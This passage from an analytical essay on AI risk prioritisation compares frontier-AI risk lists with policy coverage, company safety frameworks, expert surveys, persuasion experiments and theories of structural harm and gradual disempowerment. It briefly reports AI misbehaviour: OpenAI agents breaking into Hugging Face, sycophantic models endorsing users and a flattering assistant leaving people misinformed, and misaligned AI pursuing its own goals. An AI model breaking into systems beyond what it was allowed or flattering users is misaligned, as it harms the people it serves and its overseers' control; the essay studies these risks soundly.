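| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Partly | 160 or 112 | 62 or 48 |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | No | 82 | 24 |
| | Loss of human agency | No | 64 | 16 |
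| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralisation | No | 21 | 1 |
| | Inequality and worse jobs | No | 36 | 7 |
| | Devaluation of human effort | No | 16 | 0 |
| | Competitive dynamics | No | 251 | 41 |
| | Governance failure | No | 267 | 107 |
| | Environmental harm | No | 38 | 2 |
| AI system safety | AI pursuing its own goals | Yes | 38 | 10 |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 123 | 40 |
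| | Lack of capability or robustness | No | 261 | 71 |
| | Lack of transparency | No | 163 | 72 |
| | AI welfare and rights | No | 0 | 0 |
| | Multi-agent risks | No | 9 | 1 |

(Two rows have alternative figures because the paper attaches the definition of weapons and cyberattacks to the name of the fraud category, and the other way round.)

On this reading, the short list clearly covers three of the 24 subdomains and parts of two more. The matching takes some judgement. For instance, a broad definition of loss of control would also cover part of "loss of human agency".

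The figure of three out of 24 overstates how much the short list omits, because it depends on how finely the catalogue divides each subject. The Repository puts everything from computer viruses to nuclear weapons in one subdomain but has two for the unfair treatment of groups. Weapons specialists might have divided weapons into many more subdomains, and the same short list might then have covered half the catalogue.

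### What the federal documents cover

Hung and colleagues used data from a larger project, in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model classify more than 1,000 documents in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies. The federal documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include bills that never passed.

No risk on the short list is among the six that these documents mention most often. They mention AI pursuing its own goals exactly as often as environmental harm. The short list therefore dominates the rules written for frontier models, but not American AI policy as a whole.

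Several risks outside the short list get little attention in the collection. Power centralisation and multi-agent risks each have one document that deals with them in detail, and the devaluation of human effort has none.

These counts are rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic check of the model's accuracy is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model too readily records coverage when a document uses governance language. Its *AI Governance Map* also warns that the model misinterpreted "governance failure", so the high rank of that risk means little.

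A similar mistake might explain the 251 documents on "competitive dynamics". The category covers races that push developers to release unsafe systems, but a model could easily misclassify a bill about staying ahead of China as belonging to it. The gap between 332 documents and nine is probably too large for such errors to explain, but they may account for smaller differences.

The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Finance, for example, appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven risk domains, but banks already have strict rules on fraud and risk management. A low count is a reason to check for a gap in the law, but doesn't prove there is one.

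A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), scored 21 well-known laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. A risk scored 0 if the text did not mention it, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64. The results partly differ from the federal counts. Economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, which fits those counts, but "alignment and control" scored highest, at 1.04.

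The two studies probably disagree about control because Franklin chose texts partly for their relevance to frontier AI, while the federal collection ranges from procurement rules to research grants. Franklin's scores are one person's judgement, but the proposed explanation is plausible. AI companies already run safety tests, so rules that require them are easy to write. Dealing with lost jobs would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together.

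### Who is looking for new risks?

A shorter list makes it more important to look for the risks it leaves out. The EU Code requires companies to do this, but their own policies mostly do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk.

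This is one of 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a policy gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and so on up to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the team had treated the companies alike.

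The criteria form four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. SaferAI weights the criteria within each group by how important it considers them, and each group contributes a quarter of the total. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% therefore average 34%, the highest of the twelve. The median is 18%.

To do well on unknown risks, a company would have to promise open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. Amazon and G42 suggest that their adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia may test for "emerging risks". But Stelling and colleagues found no policy that made finding new categories of risk an explicit aim.

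SaferAI graded only what the companies' policies promise, so the near-zero scores don't mean that the companies never look for risks outside the list. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the practice was not in its policy. The study also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the 2026 rewrite or the company's separate legal framework, so it would have missed a search promised only in that framework, which was written for regulators.

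Meta scored much higher, at 75%, on a related criterion that covers whether a company has a way to add newly discovered risks to its assessments after release. It did well partly because its policy allows for "entirely new risk domains". However, Meta's process starts only once a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, and the model may already have caused smaller harms by then.

Companies also rarely explain why they leave a known risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for this. Cohere, which scored lowest overall, does explain why it rejects nuclear risks and self-replication. It considers the research on their likelihood "limited in [its] methodological maturity".

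### Why counting incidents won't settle it

A simpler way to judge the list is to compare it with harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both collect cases, largely from news reports. But the recorded harms are quite different from the risks on the short list. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found much clearer evidence for scams and bias than for biological attacks or loss of control.

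News reports are an uneven sample of AI harms. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably make the news, while a hiring tool that quietly rejects older applicants may not. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted 300 reported harms by hand into the Repository's seven domains, then tested whether GPT-4o could do the same. The aim was to study how coverage varies by country and by an outlet's political leaning. Those differences would distort any count by category.

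Even a perfect database would reveal little about rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02%. At 2%, such attacks would kill an average of 20,000 people a year, but there would still be a 94% chance of three years passing without one. After three such years, an observer should still give the higher figure a probability of about 48.5%, barely below the initial 50%, even though the two figures differ a hundredfold.

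Past incidents are also a poor guide to future risk when models improve every few months, and a low count might mean that safeguards are working. Incidents are more useful as warnings than as a count. OpenAI's agents killed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a database would record the break-in as one incident, but it is much better evidence about loss of control than another hundred reports of chatbots giving wrong answers.

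### What experts fear most

Where there are few records, researchers can ask experts for informed guesses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts respond anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own.

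Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe.

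| Risk | On the short list? | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | No | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Yes | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | No | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | No | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

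These ratings support keeping weapons and cyberattacks on the list, but not drawing a sharp line between the list and other risks. The intervals for power centralisation and weapons overlap almost completely. Even with practical safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, three of which are outside the short list: power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

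The percentages deserve little trust. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards are added, but those estimates may depend as much on who was asked as on how dangerous AI is. They specialize in AI risk and are not proven forecasters, and some had put themselves forward. Each also rated only the risks they knew well, and people who have spent years on one danger may well overrate it.

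The definition of catastrophe also treats $100 billion in losses as comparable to a million deaths. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the experts had separated AI's contribution from dangers that would exist anyway. That distinction matters most for risks like inequality, which have many other causes.

The ranking is more useful, since a general tendency to overrate danger would affect all the risks. But Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may suit sudden security harms better than gradual social ones. If so, correcting for this would move power centralisation up the ranking.

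The same MIT group produced the Repository, the count of federal documents and this survey. All three use the same 24 categories, so a flaw in the categories would affect them all.

### Should the list be short?

Severity is the most obvious reason for a short list. A company can withdraw a biased model and compensate the people it harmed, but no one can reverse the deaths from an epidemic. If regulators can halt a release for only a few reasons, a danger of irreversible mass death should be one of them. Severity is a good reason to include the risks on the list, but a weaker reason to leave others out. A small group that used AI to take lasting control of a country would also be hard to remove, and the experts rated that kind of risk almost as highly as weapons.

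Supporters can also argue that it is clear who is responsible for the listed risks. A developer can train its model to refuse to help with nerve gas, but it can't run a country's employment policy. But the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governments and regulators similar ratings.

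The companies best placed to prevent power centralisation may also benefit from it. Franklin argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. If that is right, a public authority should have the duty to prevent centralisation, probably under competition law rather than a frontier safety law.

The third argument is that a company can't comply with a rule unless somebody can test for the harm. But loss of control fails this standard. In the SaferAI study, measures against it were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on them. Lawmakers included loss of control anyway because the worst case is so bad, and they could make the same exception for other severe risks.

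Tests for a risk also tend to come after it is listed, because companies pay for tests that the law requires. If only risks that can already be tested are listed, the others may remain untested. For these, a law could start with a lighter requirement than a capability threshold, such as giving outside researchers data on how people use a model.

The argument about limited capacity is harder to answer. The chairs who drafted the EU Code thought the AI Office needed many more staff even for the present rules, and a regulator that tried to supervise 24 risks might supervise all of them badly. The companies' median score of 18% suggests that they still have much to improve in how they handle the risks they already cover, though SaferAI set a deliberately demanding standard. Critics of the short list should probably concede that most risks can't have their own thresholds, specialist testers and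 release decisions. A duty to look for new risks and report the results would require far fewer resources, and it would help regulators notice when the list needs to change.

Finally, supporters argue that other laws can deal with the harms the list omits. This is at least partly true for discrimination and privacy, although CDT found serious gaps in the EU. The argument is much less convincing for harms that arise between AI agents, because few existing laws were written to address such harms. For example, a collusion case under competition law usually requires an agreement between firms, but two pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without one.

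## Manipulation and damage to shared knowledge

Manipulation is the most disputed item on the short list. The EU Code requires companies to assess it, while the American state laws leave it out. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Experiments have since found that AI can out-argue champion debaters in text. AI could also damage shared knowledge without anyone trying to persuade people, and a manipulation threshold would not cover that.

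### What OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models' persuasiveness against that of humans. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match | OpenAI's concern |
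|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nobody: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

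OpenAI would not release a model that still rated High or Critical with safeguards in place. But those two levels are hard to test. A national leader's influence depends on skill with words, but also on fame, followers and timing, which an evaluator can't reproduce in a chat with volunteers.

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing the persuasion category in 2025. Its framework covered only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI also thought that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would continue to ban political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigate influence operations, and support technical standards that show where content came from. But it did not even make persuasion a research category,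 as it did nuclear weapons.

The first reason is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the 2023 framework defined catastrophic harm very similarly and still included persuasion. The larger change was the new requirement that a harm be immediate or irreversible, which a slow loss of trust in elections would probably not meet.

The second reason is stronger. The same speech could be used in a school debate or a covert campaign, depending on who sends it, to how many people, and under what name. A company can see some of this by monitoring accounts, but not by testing the model alone. Still, knowing how persuasive its model is would help the company decide how closely to watch those accounts.

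Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion too, because such training is one of the best ways to make a model more persuasive.

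Manipulation returned to the short list in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The entry covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks on the list, but not of manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, though it began rewriting that framework in August 2026.

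### Why Google DeepMind added it

Google DeepMind (2025) presented its new threshold as part of an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold only if it has the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour and that power is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

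The two companies disagree less about the danger than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It therefore argues against very costly protection for the model's trained parameters, but still recommends the same security level as for its biological and cyber thresholds. OpenAI took similar considerations as reasons to handle the risk outside its framework. Google DeepMind's choice seems better to me in one narrow respect, because a tentative threshold at least gives the company a reason to develop tests.

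It has begun to do so. A representative told Axios that the company had a new suite of evaluations involving people. In a study by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers randomly assign participants to a group without AI or to one of two AI groups, which differ in how explicitly the model is steering them. They record participants' attitudes before and afterwards and look for changes in behaviour. They measure efficacy (whether the manipulation works) separately from propensity (how readily the model tries it), since how often a model uses manipulative tactics might not indicate how well they work.

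### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these experiments supports some fears about AI persuasion and weakens others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed one of 707 issues with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

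The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points on average. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

Model size affected persuasiveness less than training did. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 that the chatbot produced at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from roughly 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

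That result is awkward for laws that identify dangerous models by computing power. By the study's estimate, training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's cut-off. Someone could therefore run a persuasion campaign with a model that isn't covered by the rules for the most capable models.

In the experiment, personalising the arguments never added more than one point, which gives less support to the popular fear that AI will use personal data to find each voter's weak spot. The best strategy was to offer facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. With the fact-based strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people would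 verify.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade may therefore make it less accurate, even without instructing it to lie.

### Can people still out-argue AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who are unusually good at persuasion. The team, largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes.

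The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

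The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied their old conversations, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

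The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

This matters for campaigns in which chatbots pose as neighbours. A supposed neighbour who instantly replies with 300 words of statistics isn't convincing, so a covert chatbot may have to give up the advantage of fast, detailed replies. It would still argue as well as a coached champion, and a campaign could run a million copies. The danger in that case is cheap labour, the concern behind OpenAI's Medium level in 2023.

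Today's models have clearly passed the old level defined by a conversation with a typical person, but nobody knows whether they match a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to answer that question before each release.

The final experiment tested actions as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But the canvassers had to work in text, and they may be much better at raising money on doorsteps or by phone.

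Neither set of experiments shows that AI can swing an election. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas most voters would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss policy for 14 minutes. Also, when the 2025 team contacted participants again after a month, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. Four points would still be enough to decide a close race if a campaign could reach enough people.

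The experiments also measure persuasion, which isn't always manipulation. Using good arguments to persuade someone to give to a children's charity is not a catastrophe. A regulator who wants to limit harmful manipulation has to look at the claims in the model's messages, whether those messages concealed who it was working for, and what people did as a result.

### Damage without a manipulator

Epistemic risk overlaps with manipulation, since a campaign of persuasive falsehoods would involve both. But shared knowledge could also get worse in at least four ways without anyone trying to change people's minds.

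People who rely on AI to make judgements may get worse at making them themselves. The International AI Safety Report cites a clinical study from four centres in Poland where doctors used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of cases before the tool was introduced, and in 22% after several months of using it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Spotting growths is also a visual skill, unlike checking a news story, but the reason for worrying is similar. When a tool is usually right, people have little reason to keep practising, and they become less able to notice when it is wrong.

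Another problem is flattery. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users like to hear that they are right. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, 1,604 participants used either a flattering model or a more neutral one, and some discussed conflicts from their own lives. Those who used the flattering model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly, so a company that follows its users' ratings could easily make the problem worse.

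AI may also narrow the range of views. If millions of people put similar questions to the same model, they may get similar answers, including the same mistakes. The clearest experiment I know of concerns fiction. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who got ideas from GPT-4 produced short stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled one another more. Political opinions might not behave like stories, but the possible scale is much greater. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. A slight political lean in one popular model could shift many users' opinions in the same direction, even if its developer never noticed it.

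Finally, convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. A politician caught on a recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this with more than 15,000 Americans in a study published in 2024. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was a video. These false claims did not lower general trust in the media. However, people may have believed the videos because fakes were still hard to make, so false claims could work better against video as AI improves.

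The evidence for all four is weaker than the evidence that chatbots can persuade. Researchers can finish an experiment on persuasion in an afternoon, but a loss of judgement or variety may take years to develop, and measuring it requires a comparison with people who didn't use the technology.

### A model that passes every manipulation test

Suppose 1,000 people in a town wonder whether they can safely take two medicines together. Before AI, they asked a pharmacist, and 900 got the right answer. Then a new assistant comes out that refuses to run influence campaigns, never uses deceptive tactics, and has no stake in what anyone believes.

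Before release, evaluators test the assistant on people who haven't spoken to a pharmacist. Of every 1,000, 600 start with the right answer, and the assistant confirms it. The other 400 start with the wrong answer. The assistant corrects 240 of them but leaves 160 mistaken because it tends to agree with its users. Accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. The assistant passes the manipulation tests and even seems good for public knowledge.

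After release, people stop going to the pharmacist because asking the AI is quicker. The town's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If a million people across a country had the same question, 60,000 more of them would now be wrong. No one manipulated them, and each conversation, taken alone, either helped or did no harm.

Lowering the persuasion threshold would not catch this. A better assistant would correct all 400 mistaken people, changing more minds than the flattering one, so a test that measured only changes in belief would rank the better assistant as more dangerous.

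In the example, the assistant replaced a better source, the pharmacist, and a test of the model alone would not show this. To detect this kind of harm, researchers would have to follow people for months, check whether their beliefs were true, and compare them with similar people who still used other sources. Companies could help by sharing data on what people ask and how often the model agrees with a false assumption. Such studies are slower and less certain than a test before release, and they would rarely give a clear reason to block a model, but they could show a developer that its assistant should be less agreeable.

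### Are these fears overstated?

In a 2023 article, *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI. Demand limits their effect, because most people see little misinformation and those who seek it out already find plenty. Better fakes would add little, since crude ones already satisfy the people who want to believe them. The three researchers also doubted that personalisation would make much difference, and the 2025 experiment has largely proved them right.

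Other evidence supports their view. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. The International AI Safety Report's findings on influence operations, which seem to have reached few people, are consistent with this. Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. If people constantly hear that anything might be fake, they may stop believing genuine recordings, which would help dishonest politicians.

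I think this is a good case against treating a flood of fake posts as a catastrophe comparable to a biological attack. It is less convincing about chatbots, because the demand argument depends on false content having to compete for attention, and people who ask a chatbot a question often have nothing else in front of them. Conversation also persuades better than a written message. Participants in the 2025 experiment could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but they went on for an average of seven.

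The field experiments on campaigns are harder to dismiss. They involved real voters choosing between candidates they often already knew, while the AI experiments mostly measured opinions on single policies, which people may hold less strongly. Better evidence would come from campaigns that use chatbots openly with randomly chosen voters and check the effect weeks later. For now, predicting that AI will decide elections goes well beyond what the persuasion experiments have found.

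The sceptics' argument doesn't answer the worry about reliance or flattery, because it is mainly about false content that somebody produces and somebody else has to believe. In the town with the pharmacist, people asked an ordinary question and trusted an assistant that was usually right. They had no propaganda to ignore and no unusual appetite for falsehood.

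## Structural harms without a single incident or culprit

The damage in the pharmacist's town fits neither of the usual categories of AI risk, misuse and accident, because nobody there lied and the assistant did not malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a third perspective, structure, to cover how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings.

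In one of their examples, European armies before the First World War depended on interlocking railway timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the war, though others dispute that. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, starting a war that need not involve any AI system.

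Incentives can also help cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

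Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the level of risk would change if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

"Structural" also has a looser meaning. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah took it to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By that standard the Uber crash would not count as structural, because the engineers did something wrong, even if under pressure.

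### Collapse without a decisive moment

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slower route, which she calls accumulative:

1. Many AI systems cause smaller harms in different parts of society, such as fraud, job losses and intrusive surveillance.
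2. These harms spread and make one another worse.
3. Together they weaken society's ability to recover from shocks.
4. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information start rioting, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

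The argument assumes that the harms interact, and that they do so faster than societies can repair the damage. To see how much interaction can matter, suppose that five essential systems, including the power grid and the banks, each have a 10% chance of failing in a bad year. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together in one bad year out of 100,000. But if a grid failure gives each of the other four a 50% chance of failing too, independently of the rest, the chance of losing all five becomes 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160. Each system could still have a 10% risk overall, so a regulator who studied them one at a time would notice no difference.

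Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because most economies recovered within a few years. She also considers the complaint that nobody could track so many small harms, and answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, however, which makes her hypothesis hard to test.

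*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that her feedback loops only make matters worse and that her society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality people notice what is happening and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI.

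This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her account allows for partial recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička also concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. But he is right that her argument needs to explain why resistance would keep failing, and it doesn't. Resistance might not make the world safer either, because Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

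### Institutions that no longer need people

A society could also keep running smoothly while its people lost any say in it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, first released in January 2025) makes the best-known case that this is a danger.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people now. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI improves, it could become a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another. Any firm or country that kept people in these roles would risk falling behind its competitors, so most would replace them despite any doubts. Institutions that needed people less would then have less reason to look after them.

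Losses in one area would also make losses in another harder to resist. People with less money usually have less political influence, for instance, and a culture produced mostly by AI might persuade them that handing over control was sensible. All of this could happen without anyone seizing power or any model disobeying its owner.

The argument depends on the premise that institutions serve people largely because they need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports this with the example of "rentier states", which live off resources such as oil instead of their citizens' labour and so have little incentive to care for their citizens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" is an exaggeration. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it remains a democracy with generous public services. It already had strong democratic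 institutions when it found the oil, so the outcome may depend on whether citizens secure their rights before the state stops needing their work.

The main objection is that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to humans, who should end up richer than ever. Rob Wiblin raised this in a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. Duvenaud agreed that it was a great idea to try to set up protections of this kind.

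*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes the objection further, arguing that even if AI systems earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. The leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a way out. The post concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with people's, or end with power in the hands of a few humans. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than those two outcomes.

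Supporters of the argument can reply that property is worth something only while a state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work, but in a world without paid work they would have nothing to go back to. An AI system might also serve a ministry or a company faithfully without serving any person in it. Formal authority is no guarantee of real power, since Britain still collects taxes in the King's name but he doesn't decide how to spend them. (His predecessors did not give up that power quietly, though. It took a civil war and a revolution.)

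The ownership objection weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but if only a few owners and officials keep their power, everyone else still loses theirs. The post accepts that ordinary competition could bring this about without anyone plotting it.

The post also suggests that people could leave the problem for later, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. But if the argument is right, they would gradually lose their bargaining power while they waited. The same point limits Jedlička's objection that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate organised resistance, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. His doubt that the result would be "global and permanent" is more convincing, because the EU, the United States and China are adopting AI under very different institutions.

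### What the employment figures can establish

Researchers can already check whether the first step of this argument, AI replacing workers, is happening. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment in this group had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers, while employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched worker surveys to official records and found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found the evidence split in the same way.

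Other causes might partly explain the American result. Interest rates rose at about the same time, and technology companies cut back on hiring. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but they couldn't randomly assign which workers would face competition from AI.

Even if AI caused the entire fall, this would be very little evidence of catastrophe. A country can have fewer junior programmers without its government needing citizens any less. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions still bring in about half of government revenue. If that share fell sharply and stayed low while governments paid less attention to voters, that would be much better evidence for gradual disempowerment. The employment studies don't test for this, and they provide even less evidence on whether several small harms could combine into a collapse.

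### A coup with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger with obvious culprits, a small group or even one person who uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. But the danger belongs in this section because the loss of a check that societies have always relied on makes such a coup possible.

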